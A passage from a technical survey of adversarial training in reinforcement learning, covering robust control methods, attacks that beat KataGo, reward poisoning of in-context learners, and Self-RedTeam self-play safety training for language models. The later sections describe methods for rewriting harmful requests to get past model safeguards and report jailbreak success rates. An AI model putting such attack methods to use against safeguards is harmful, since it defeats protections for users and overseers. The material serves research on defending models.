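The method needs no extra environment steps, but Andam and colleagues say it requires two additional networks. One estimates the counterfactual error. The other predicts the reward for taking an action in neighbouring states, because a recorded step contains the reward only for the state the agent was in. Errors in this reward model can affect the estimated damage, a source of error that WocaR-RL and VALT do not have.

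Andam and colleagues left the method out of their results because it had not converged after 2 million training steps. The other methods they compared trained for the same number of steps, which counts against using this one when training steps are limited. It could still perform well with longer training or other settings.

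## Attackers that disturb forces, actions or physics

WocaR-RL and VALT need special derivations to avoid running environment steps to train an attacker, because an attacker that falsifies observations and its target agent observe different things. The problem is simpler when the attacker pushes the robot, alters its action or sets its mass and friction, because both learners observe the true state and go through the same transitions with opposite rewards. Each recorded step can therefore train both of them.

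### Sharing samples between two opposed learners

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s while the attacker takes action b, for example a push. The simulator returns a reward r and a next state s′ that depend on both. For fixed policies π and ν, the agent's value satisfies

Q(s, a, b) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′), ν(s′)) ]

The attacker's reward is −r, so its value is −Q. If r = 3, γ = 0.9 and the next state is worth 20 to the agent, the same transition gives a target of 21 for the agent and −21 for the attacker. The two can therefore share one critic. The agent updates its policy to raise Q, and the attacker updates its own to lower it.

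When both players choose as well as they can, the value of a state becomes

V(s) = max over μ of min over ν of E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

where μ and ν are now probability distributions over the two players' actions in s. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, go through the standard theory for a finite set of states. Each update with this equation shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, and the order of max and min makes no difference as long as both players may randomise. The agent therefore has a stationary policy that is best from every state at once, which an agent facing false observations may not have.

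RARL, which trains the agent and a force-applying attacker in alternating turns, does not use this symmetry. A batch collected during the agent's turn contains everything the attacker would need to learn, but TRPO and PPO are on-policy, and the agent has changed by the time the attacker's turn comes. RARL therefore discards the batch and collects another, so each batch trains one learner when it could have trained both.

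A replay buffer avoids this waste if the critic receives both the agent's action a and the attacker's choice b as inputs. The program can then compute the target for a stored record using both players' current policies. If the critic receives only a, old records become misleading because their rewards also reflect what an outdated attacker did. When the players share a buffer and the critic receives both inputs, the attacker needs no environment steps of its own, and the step ratio falls from 2 to 1.

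### Action-robust training

Tessler and colleagues study attackers that alter the policy's actions before they reach the motors. They define two versions, and in each a single number, α, sets the attacker's strength.

In the probabilistic version, the robot executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and the attacker's action otherwise, which resembles an occasional shove. In the noisy version, the robot always executes the mixture (1 − α)a + αb, where a is the agent's action and b is the attacker's. This resembles a constant force such as extra weight. For example, let α = 0.1, and say the agent chooses a torque of 0.5 and the attacker chooses −1. In the probabilistic version, the robot executes 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. In the noisy version, it always executes 0.35.

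The probabilistic version has a convenient structure. Suppose the reward is 1, and in the next state the agent's action is worth 10 and the attacker's is worth 2. With γ = 0.9, the target is

1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) = 9.28

The two actions appear in separate terms, so neither the agent nor the attacker gains by randomising. The agent can pick the action with the highest value, and the attacker can pick the one with the lowest.

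In the noisy version, the effect of the attacker's action depends on the agent's action. Tessler and colleagues give a one-step example in which both players choose a number between −1 and 1 and the agent's reward is the square of the mixture. With α = 0.1, an agent that always plays 1 gets (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, because the attacker answers with −1. An agent that plays 1 or −1 with equal probability gets at least 0.81 on average, because the attacker can't predict which one it will play.

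For the probabilistic version, they also prove that a form of alternating training converges. In each round, the agent finds its best response to the current attacker, and the attacker then moves a fraction η of the way toward the actions with the lowest value. The agent's value never rises from one round to the next and never drops below the equilibrium, so the pair can't cycle as it does in the corridor game. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − η + γη. At γ = 0.99, the error is guaranteed to halve within about 69 rounds if η = 1 and within about 693 if η = 0.1. The proof assumes exact values and best responses, which neural networks do not provide.

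The practical algorithm, AR-DDPG, adds an attacker to DDPG:

```
repeat for every environment step:
    combine the agent's and attacker's actions, add exploration noise
    execute the result; store (s, executed action, r, s′)

    repeat N times:
        draw a batch from the buffer
        change the agent to raise Q
        move the critic toward its target

    draw a batch from the buffer
    change the attacker to lower Q
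```

The critic needs only the executed action as input, because only that action affects the simulator. AR-DDPG therefore takes no extra environment steps and adds only the attacker's policy network and a slowly updated copy of it, which DDPG uses to compute targets. With N = 10, the attacker gets one update for every ten agent updates. However, the published pseudocode performs all N agent updates after a single environment step, so code that follows it literally would do far more computation per step than ordinary DDPG.

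Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper, training five agents per setting. They tried five values of α, several update ratios and three kinds of exploration. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version showed no clear pattern, and small changes to its settings could change the result drastically. For the other MuJoCo tasks, they used α = 0.1 for both versions, with N = 10 for the probabilistic version and N = 1 for the noisy one, without further tuning.

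On most tasks, both versions earned more reward than DDPG, both when nothing disturbed the robot and when the researchers changed its mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones. The gains appear only in plots, so their exact size is hard to state. Part of the benefit on Hopper seems to come from exploration, because the probabilistic version beat DDPG even when its own exploration noise was off and DDPG's was on. On InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the attacker may have been too strong for the agent to ever learn to balance.

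In another experiment, they let the agent collect data without interference and used the attacker only in the updates. The noisy version kept nearly all its advantage, so an engineer could train it on a real robot without making the robot execute harmful actions. The probabilistic version lost its advantage, apparently because it needs the attacker's actions in the data.

Agents performed worse when the attacker received more updates than the agent, although in the theory for the probabilistic version the order shouldn't matter. The total number of training steps stayed the same, so the agent also received fewer updates, which could explain the result even if the theory holds.

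### M2TD3: physical parameters as a critic input

Some disturbances do not change from step to step. For example, robot arms from one production line differ slightly in mass, but each arm's mass stays constant while it works. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) describes such differences with a short list of physical parameters ω, fixed during each episode, and looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst ω in a known range.

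Their method, M2TD3, builds on TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. The critic takes ω as an extra input:

Q(s, a, ω) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′), ω) ]

The attacker is then only a guess at the worst parameters, ω̂, which is one to three numbers in the experiments. Each update uses the critic's gradient to change ω̂ so that Q falls, and also changes the policy so that Q rises. No second policy or critic has to learn from experience.

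A single guess at the worst physics parameters can get stuck at a local worst case, so M2TD3 keeps five. Each update finds the guess with the lowest average critic value and changes only that guess and the policy. M2TD3 replaces a guess with a random one if it gets too close to another or has been the worst in no more than about 5% of recent updates. On InvertedPendulum with an unknown pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one guess, 822 with five and 907 with ten. It fell to 541 when M2TD3 didn't replace guesses that were rarely the worst. The standard errors were around 100, so the difference between five and ten guesses could be noise.

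The critic also needs data from the whole range of ω, or its gradient will point to the wrong parameters. Each episode uses random parameters for the first 100,000 steps, then parameters sampled near the five guesses, with a spread that gradually narrows. On HalfCheetah, the friction value that hurt the agent most kept moving between roughly 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training, and the guesses followed it.

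The method adds little computation, only a few more critic inputs and five critic evaluations per policy update. But it requires a simulator whose parameters the program can set before every episode, so it can't run directly on a physical robot.

Tanabe and colleagues also argue that training in turns can diverge on problems where small simultaneous steps converge. Let the agent choose x to maximise, and the attacker y to minimise,

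y² − x² + 3xy

The solution is x = y = 0. The agent's best response to y is x = 1.5y, and the attacker's best response to x is y = −1.5x, so each round of alternating best responses multiplies the distance from the solution by 2.25. If both players instead take gradient steps of size 0.1 simultaneously, each step multiplies the distance by about 0.85, and they spiral toward the solution.

Simultaneous updates work here because the squared terms pull each player back toward zero. The corridor game has no such terms, and simultaneous updates spiral outward there, so they do not always prevent cycling. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that stopping each turn early also reduces the problem, but they point out that RARL's critic still lacks the attacker's choice as an input.

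### Results at equal numbers of steps

The same paper compares several methods, giving each 2 million environment steps for one uncertain parameter, 4 million for two and 5 million for three. The simplest competitor is domain randomisation, which draws new physical parameters at random for each episode and otherwise trains as usual. It has no attacker and adds no overhead. The researchers also adapted RARL so that its attacker chooses a single set of physical parameters, regardless of the state, instead of forces. They replaced its on-policy algorithm with DDPG.

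They trained ten agents per method and tested them at evenly spaced parameter values, with 30 episodes per value. The table shows tasks with one uncertain parameter. Single numbers are worst-case returns, and pairs give the worst-case return, then the average over all parameter values. "Plain TD3" trained only with the default physics.

| Task and uncertain parameter | Plain TD3 | RARL (DDPG) | Randomised physics | M2TD3 |
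|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, torso mass | 2,220 | −1,240 | 3,510 / 5,250 | 3,840 / 4,510 |
| HalfCheetah, friction | −340 | −550 | 3,190 / 5,930 | 3,140 / 3,890 |
| Hopper, friction | 400 | 332 | 528 / 2,570 | 621 / 2,680 |
| Walker, friction | 680 | 90 | 2,190 / 3,590 | 2,830 / 3,700 |
| InvertedPendulum, pole mass | 24 | 153 | 318 / 932 | 822 / 966 |
| HalfCheetah, narrower friction range | 30 | −520 | 6,760 / 8,110 | 5,270 / 6,000 |
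| Hopper, narrower friction range | 2,840 | 510 | 3,420 / 3,440 | 2,880 / 2,960 |

Randomised physics is a strong baseline. M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return on 13 of the 19 tasks and the higher average return on six, with randomised physics ahead on the rest. Several of M2TD3's wins are within the noise, including the one on Hopper in the table. Its advantage is clearest on the pendulum and on Ant when the masses of the torso and one leg both vary. In that Ant task, its worst-case return was 4,130, compared with 1,640 for randomised physics.

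On the narrow ranges, training with randomised physics does better even in the worst case. When performance hardly depends on the parameters, a policy that is good on average is good everywhere, and the harder max-min problem only hinders training. On Hopper with the narrower range, M2TD3 did barely better than plain TD3. A softer version, which trains the policy on a weighted average of the five guesses instead of the single worst one, beat randomised physics in the worst case on 15 of the 19 tasks but still lost on both narrow ranges.

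RARL did worse than randomised physics on 18 tasks, and on several it did worse than no robust training. Its use of DDPG explains only part of this, because a version of M2TD3 with DDPG in place of TD3 still beat RARL in the worst case on all 19 tasks. RARL's attacker was designed to apply forces and Tanabe and colleagues repurposed it, so these results do not show that RARL fails at its original purpose. However, they also extended M2TD3 to forces, using a critic that takes both players' actions, and report better worst-case performance than RARL there too.

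Training against an attacker with too much freedom can also hurt the agent. M3DDPG, another off-policy method in the comparison, also gives its critic the parameters as input, but it assumes that the worst parameters can change at every step. The DDPG version of M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks. A robot whose friction could change every few milliseconds would need a more cautious gait than one with unknown but constant friction, and the tests included only constant parameters.

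None of these returns can be compared with those for false observations. Nakanishi and colleagues excluded methods for uncertain physics from their experiments because the problem settings differ.

### Populations of attackers

M2TD3 uses five guesses to avoid fitting the agent to one disturbance. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, apply the same idea to attackers that have their own policies. They found that an agent trained against one attacker was often still easy for a new one to exploit. Their method starts several attackers from different random weights and draws one of them for each episode, so the agent can't specialise against any single attacker.

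The number of extra environment steps depends on how much data each attacker needs. If the agent and the current attacker learn from the same episodes, using five attackers adds no steps to a run of 2 million, but each attacker learns from only about 400,000 of them. Giving every attacker the full 2 million would take 10 million steps. Either way, there are five attacker networks instead of one, but the number of updates need not grow fivefold because only the attackers that collected data have anything to learn from.

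Vinitsky and colleagues report that agents trained against a population of attackers were harder to exploit than agents trained against one attacker, and about as robust as agents trained with randomised physics. The second result weakens the case for a population when engineers can list the uncertain parameters in advance, because randomisation then takes less compute. A population is more useful when they don't know what might go wrong.

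When attackers are drawn uniformly, the agent's average return can hide a dangerous one. For example, an agent that earns 100, 40, 35, 30 and 10 against five attackers averages 43, although one attacker holds it to 10. Training only on the lowest return may make the agent prepare for a single implausible opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) instead averages the returns against the few most damaging attackers. With three of them, the agent in this example scores 25.

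Dong and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 with a variational method, which replaces the list of attackers with a probability distribution over attackers. The method searches for the most harmful distribution, so the attack never depends on one extreme opponent. Imperfect optimisation can still leave the attacker too weak, so the agent trains to raise a low quantile of its returns under that distribution, such as the 10th percentile. The method still needs many episodes under attack, because most episodes give little information about the worst ones, which makes a low quantile harder to estimate than an average.

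### Attackers that become rational gradually

A training program can keep the attacker's limit fixed and make it choose less effective disturbances at first, instead of gradually raising the limit while the agent learns the task.

Game theorists describe imperfect choice with the quantal response equilibrium, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some chance. In its most common form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the action's payoff and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. Suppose one push would lower the agent's score by 10 points and another would lower it by 8. The attacker picks the more harmful push 55% of the time at τ = 10, 88% at τ = 1 and practically always at τ = 0.1.

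As the temperature approaches zero, the softened equilibrium becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) explains that the softened version is easier to learn because it is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs, whereas a perfectly rational player may switch actions because of a tiny error in its estimates.

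*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, by Reddi and colleagues, lowers the temperature during training for attackers that apply forces. It does this with an entropy bonus, like the one in SAC. The attacker begins with a large bonus and pushes almost at random. The bonus then shrinks until the attacker is nearly rational, so the agent ends up training against a full-strength opponent. VALT softens its attacker in a similar way but doesn't need to remove the softening, because its aim is a stable target.

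Reddi and colleagues report higher returns and better robustness than RARL on MuJoCo walking and navigation tasks. The schedule adds no networks and negligible computation, but its speed is another setting to tune. The attacker still has to learn, so any saving in environment steps must come from fewer failed or unstable runs.

### Entropy bonuses as a defence

SAC gives the agent itself an entropy bonus, and this bonus is already a mild form of robust training. A one-step example with n actions shows why. Let an attacker subtract x(a) from the reward of each action a, where a negative x(a) is a gift. The attacker chooses the x values after seeing the agent's policy, but they must satisfy

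Σₐ exp( x(a)/τ ) ≤ n

This rule makes it expensive to concentrate a large loss on one action. The attacker does the most damage with x(a) = τ log(n π(a)), which takes the most from the actions the agent uses most. The agent's expected reward is then

E[r] + τH(π) − τ log n

where H is the entropy of the policy. The last term is constant, so an agent that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus is also maximising its worst-case reward against this attacker.

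Suppose two actions give rewards of 10 and 9, and τ = 2. If the agent always takes the first action, the attacker can cut its reward by up to 1.39, from 10 to 8.61. If the agent picks between them with equal probability, it averages 9.5, and the attacker can't reduce that average because it can lower one reward only by raising the other at least as much. The best policy takes the first action 62% of the time and guarantees an average reward of at least 9.56.

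Eysenbach and Levine's proof extends this guarantee to longer tasks. For changes in the dynamics, it gives a lower bound on performance, but only if the agent is trained on a transformed reward instead of the task's usual one. The bonus needs no attacker, and no networks or environment steps beyond those of ordinary SAC. But its temperature determines which disturbances the guarantee covers, and these may not be the ones an engineer wants covered. Schott and colleagues think that methods based on noise and exploration are suitable for smooth variations in the environment, but generally not for preparing an agent for specific attacks.

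Derman, Geist and Mannor worked out a more general link between robustness and regularisation in 2021. A robust MDP is a Markov decision process in which the rewards and transition probabilities may lie anywhere within a given set, and the agent wants the best return under the worst of them. Solving one directly requires a separate minimisation for every state in every update. If the sets are balls around the estimated values, the minimisation has a known answer, and the update becomes an ordinary one minus a penalty:

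(reward radius + γ · transition radius · ‖V‖) · ‖π‖

Here ‖π‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities in the state, which is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two actions. When rewards are uncertain, the penalty therefore depends only on the policy, as with the entropy bonus. When transitions are uncertain, it also depends on the size of the value function, because a wrong transition does more harm when states differ greatly in value.

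With this formula, planning takes about as long per update as in an ordinary problem. The formula is hard to scale up because it uses the length of V over all states, which is easy to compute for a table but has no direct counterpart for a robot with continuous observations. The approach is more useful for explaining why regularisers help than as a replacement for M2TD3.

### How many samples robustness needs

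All these methods are designed to avoid the attacker's environment steps. According to statistical theory, whether robustness requires additional samples even for the best possible algorithm depends on which changes the attacker may make.

The standard setting has S states, A actions and a simulator that can produce a transition from any state and action on request. Learning an ordinary policy within a small error e of the best one requires on the order of

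SA / ( (1−γ)³ e² )

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. Shi and colleagues extended this result to robust MDPs in 2023. They first limited the attacker by total variation distance, so that it could move at most a probability σ from some next states to others. The requirement becomes

SA / ( (1−γ)² · max(1−γ, σ) · e² )

Robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, and at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it needs about a tenth as many.

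The reason is that the attacker makes the distant future less important. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without an attacker, two states can differ in value by as much as 1/(1−γ) = 100. But from any state, the attacker can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ. A good position is therefore soon lost, and the largest possible difference drops to

1 / ( 1 − γ(1−σ) ) ≈ 9.2

Smaller differences between next states take fewer samples to average out.

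The chi-squared divergence, another common measure, leads to the opposite result. It limits the size of each change relative to the original probability, so the attacker can make a rare event many times more likely. With a limit of 1, an accident with a probability of 0.0001 can become about a hundred times as likely. The learner has to estimate that small probability accurately, which requires many samples because the event almost never occurs. Shi and colleagues found that the number of samples required grows to the order of SA/((1−γ)⁴e²), which is about 100 times the ordinary requirement at γ = 0.99.

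| Attacker's limit, at γ = 0.99 | Samples relative to ordinary learning |
|---|---|
| Total variation, σ = 0.01 | about 1 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, σ = 1 | about 100 |

The probabilistic attacker of Tessler and colleagues is of the kind that needs fewer samples. Taking control with probability α changes the transition probabilities by at most α in total variation, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes that action uncertainty and transition uncertainty are closely related. The theory leaves out constant factors that could be large, and it covers small tables of states, which are far from a robot controlled by neural networks. But for attackers of this kind, alternating training doubles the environment steps because of how the algorithm works, not because the problem requires it.

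The assumption that a simulator can start from any state also matters, because an agent that must reach each state through its own actions may never visit the ones to which an attacker could send it. Lu and colleagues showed in 2024 that without such a simulator, learning can become extremely hard under a total variation limit unless the problem has additional structure. Advis has the same difficulty when its recorded trajectories contain no falls. An action attacker avoids this problem because the robot can execute every harmful action during training, and the simulator then computes what happens next.

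## Go programs and language models trained against attackers

The walking robots in the benchmarks have small networks, so even a doubled training run takes only hours. Go programs and language models use far larger networks and need many passes through them for a single game or answer. How much the attacker adds to training also varies much more. In one Go experiment, the attackers used 18 times as much computation as the agent's defence, while in a language-model experiment, the attacker increased training time by less than half.

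### The weakness in KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. More visits make KataGo stronger, and a recent version is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies during its own search, but it could not read the weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group and then capture the whole ring. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move and 72% at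 10 million. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

Training the attacker took 2,223 GPU-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 graphics card), about 10% of the 21,681 used to train KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games, later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions that contain the ring. This defence needs no attacker during training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the resulting versions against newly trained attackers and tried two further defences of their own. The compute shares below include the compute used to train the older attackers from which the new ones started.

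| KataGo version | Attacker's compute as a share of the agent's | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Five months of hand-made positions | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| One year | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| One year, attack without a ring | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| 17 months | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| 17 months | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

The defence worked well against attacks included in training. After the developer added positions from the two attacks on the one-year version, those attacks' win rates fell to 3% at 4,096 visits and 0% at 512. But adapting an older attacker to the 17-month version took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, and produced the results in the last two rows of the table.

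### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues then trained the original, undefended KataGo and an attacker in turns. In each defence turn, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary strength. In each attack turn, the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the new KataGo, which started at a low number of visits. This number usually doubled once the attacker won 75% of games, so the amount of search set the difficulty, much as ε does in a gradual schedule.

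| Part of the training | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacker | 2,223 | 10% |
| Nine defence turns | 282 | 1.3% |
| First eight attack turns | 4,110 | 19% |
| Ninth attack turn, used only as a test | 1,005 | 4.6% |

How much compute co-training adds again depends on the baseline. The first eight attack turns raise the total almost sixteenfold over the defence turns alone, but everything before the final test adds only 31% to the compute for KataGo's whole training. Co-training therefore adds proportionally less for an engineer who already has a strong agent than for one who co-trains a robot from the start, though the attacker accounts for nearly all of the extra compute.

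Defence took little compute because KataGo quickly learned to beat a fixed opponent. In the first defence turn, its win rate stopped improving after 14 of the 61 GPU-days. The attacker's network is small, but each of its training games requires KataGo's large network to search for moves, and the compute needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of visits. Poor settings also increased the compute used. In the fourth attack turn, Tseng and colleagues spent 420 GPU-days training against a half-finished version of KataGo, a stage they later suspected they could have skipped.

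With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat the latest attacker and all the earlier ones. Its training data still included games from every previous defence turn, which on-policy methods such as PPO would have discarded. Each new attacker also usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo, so the results don't show the cycling that can occur when attacker and defender train in turns. The results also don't show that attackers eventually stop finding ways to win.

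The attacker from the ninth attack turn, which KataGo had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its total training used 26% as much computation as the defended agent's. For a more independent test, Tseng and colleagues started another attacker from an early saved version that had not yet discovered the ring attack, and trained it only against the final KataGo. It found a different version of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using 5% of the defended agent's training compute.

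At 4,096 visits, that attacker won only 4% of games, while the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. A third attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5% over the same range. The nine rounds made the program harder to exploit when it searched deeply, but a long series of attackers still found ways to beat it. The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo at equal search.

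Go players see the ring attacks as nearly the same, and a player who can stop one can stop the others, but KataGo apparently learned each defence separately. One suspected cause was its convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer instead. An adapted attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that trains against itself has an opponent that shares its blind spot and never exploits it.

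### Training once for many tasks

Attackers in Go exploit one trained agent on one task. An in-context learner is meant to handle many tasks, so its adversarial training doesn't have to be repeated for each one.

The decision-pretrained transformer (DPT), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts the best next action from a record of states, actions and rewards in the current task. It learns to do this from many training tasks whose best actions are known. On a new task, its weights stay fixed and only the record grows. Unlike an ordinary trained policy, DPT still uses rewards after training, so false rewards can then make its predictions worse.

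*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) co-trained DPT with attackers that falsify rewards. The simplest tasks are bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among five options with unknown average rewards. In the main tests, the attacker could change the reward in 40% of steps, and a penalty limited the size of its changes.

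Suppose the best option gives an average reward of 0.9 and another gives 0.6. An attacker that subtracts 1 from the best option's reward in 40% of the steps lowers its observed average to 0.5, so a learner that chooses by average reward picks the wrong option. A learner designed for such attacks could detect that the best option's rewards fall into two clusters, near 0.9 and −0.1, and ignore the lower one.

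The training method, AT-DPT, uses 200 tasks at a time, each with its own attacker. In every round:

1. The agent takes 500 steps in each task while the attackers falsify some of the rewards.
2. Each attacker learns from the true rewards how to lower the agent's return.
3. The agent learns to predict the best action from the falsified record.

The agent and the attackers learn from the same environment steps, so training the attackers requires no extra steps. Sasnauskas and colleagues report training length in rounds instead of hours. In the basic bandit tests, 20 rounds equal 2 million environment steps.

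The table shows regret, which is the reward lost over 500 steps compared with always choosing the best option. Lower regret is better. These agents trained for 400 rounds. An adaptive attacker can change its behaviour based on what the agent has done so far.

| Method | No attack | Random falsification | Fixed attackers | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT, trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 39.7 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
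| AT-DPT, trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| DPT without adversarial training | 12.1 | 37.3 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 9.1 | 34.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| crUCB, designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 32.0 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

AT-DPT has far lower regret than any other method against the kind of attacker it trained with. But training against fixed attackers gives almost no protection from adaptive ones. Under random falsification, the versions trained against fixed and adaptive attackers both do slightly worse than the alternatives. Against fixed attackers, the version trained against adaptive ones has a regret of 38.0, two thirds higher than the 22.8 of the version trained against fixed ones, though Sasnauskas and colleagues call this disadvantage "quite small".

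The tests may also overstate how well AT-DPT resists attacks. The researchers used attackers trained against another copy of AT-DPT with a different random start, so that the agent would not have seen them before. A new attacker trained against the finished agent itself, as in the Go experiments, could do more damage.

The advantage was smaller in Darkroom2, where the agent searches a grid for the better of two goals. Against attackers aimed at AT-DPT, AT-DPT earned a reward of 242, compared with 216 for ordinary DPT and 237 for natural policy gradient, a conventional learning algorithm. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and ordinary DPT 307.

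The conventional algorithm trained for 100 episodes, or 20,000 steps, on every new task, while AT-DPT could perform well in its first episode. But AT-DPT's adversarial training took 16 million steps (400 rounds of 200 steps in each of 200 tasks), so it saves steps overall only after about 800 new tasks, even without counting the original pretraining. AT-DPT's training also requires knowing the best actions. In the bandit tasks, replacing 30% of the best actions with the second-best option raised regret under attack from 24 to 41.

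### One language model in both roles

Safety training for language models usually relies on a fixed collection of harmful requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adds an attacker that keeps learning. Its method, Self-RedTeam, uses one model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The attacker rewrites a request to make it harder to handle correctly, and the defender answers the rewritten request. In each role, the model first writes reasoning that the other role does not see.

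A separate judge model with 7 billion weights decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. If each part of the reward counts for one point, the defender scores:

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | harmful | −2 |
| Benign | harmless and helpful | 2 |
| Benign | refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward. Half the original requests are benign, because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything. Both roles also get a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets another for keeping harmful requests harmful and benign requests benign.

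Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every request safely. If the defender answered one request unsafely, the attacker could send that request every time, and the defender would then do better by always refusing. They use a simplified reward in the proof and define a safe answer as one the judge classifies as safe. They don't prove that training reaches an equilibrium.

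Because the two roles share weights, only one model has to be held in memory and updated. But the same weights receive opposite rewards for the same exchange, so the program normalises each role's advantages separately, which the researchers found critical.

### Hours of training

The researchers trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs, and a typical run took two to four hours. They compared self-play with training the defender alone on fixed requests. Some runs also included ordinary conversation examples.

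| Training | Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed requests | 1 h 51 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Self-play | 2 h 43 min | 2 h 14 min |
| Fixed requests and conversation | 3 h 35 min | 2 h 35 min |
| Self-play and conversation | 3 h 33 min | 2 h 59 min |

Without the conversation examples, the attacker increases the time by 44% to 47% because it adds training samples. Only half the requests go through the attacker, so 100 requests produce 50 rewritten requests in addition to the 100 answers. In the cost formula, k is therefore 0.5, compared with 1 for ATLA.

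The conversation examples added more time than the attacker did for both models, but they seem necessary. Self-play alone lowered the 14-billion-weight Qwen model's score in a comparison of general answers from 37% to 21%, and training on fixed requests lowered it to 23%. With conversation examples, the self-play model scored 38%.

### Attacks not seen in training

The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for the original model, after training on fixed requests, and after self-play. Both kinds of training included conversation examples.

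| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 87 / 66 / 54 | 27 / 19 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 86 / 57 / 49 | 28 / 16 / 16 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 74 / 51 / 37 | 13 / 8 / 6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 68 / 26 / 21 | 26 / 14 / 14 |

Self-play helps consistently on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests used in training. On HarmBench, whose stored attacks come from many other methods, self-play adds little or nothing for two of the four models. Much of the improvement over the original models comes from safety training on fixed requests, which needs no attacker.

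Liu and colleagues also tested the Qwen models with three attacks that adapt to the model's answers. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play lowered the success rate from 22% to 11% for PAIR, which repeatedly revises a request, and from 17% to 11% for AutoDAN, an evolutionary search. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%, a difference of only five cases out of 50. The comparison leaves out models trained on fixed requests, so it can't show how much of the gain is due to the attacker.

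During training, the share of harmless answers came close to 100%. X-Teaming's later success suggests that the training attacker was too weak or too narrow. Its training lasted about 200 updates, and each game ended after one answer, so the training never included attacks that develop over a conversation.

Using one model for both roles can also weaken the attacker. Llama refused 25% of requests to write an attack because its existing safety training carried over into the attacking role. The Qwen models almost never refused. Llama still became safer, but its defender practised against fewer real attacks than expected from the settings.

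Training the defender alongside the attacker keeps the attacks varied. When the researchers trained an attacker against a fixed model, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, but in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Separate attackers and tool-using agents

Using separate models for the attacker and defender keeps refusals from spreading between the roles, but both models need memory and training. *MAGIC* (2026) uses separate models and trains them in turns. Before alternating, it trains the attacker on example attacks so that the attacker doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

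*MAGIC* uses GRPO, which compares several answers to the same request instead of training a critic network. The models must therefore generate several times as much text. Self-RedTeam's algorithm also works without a critic but generates only one answer per request.

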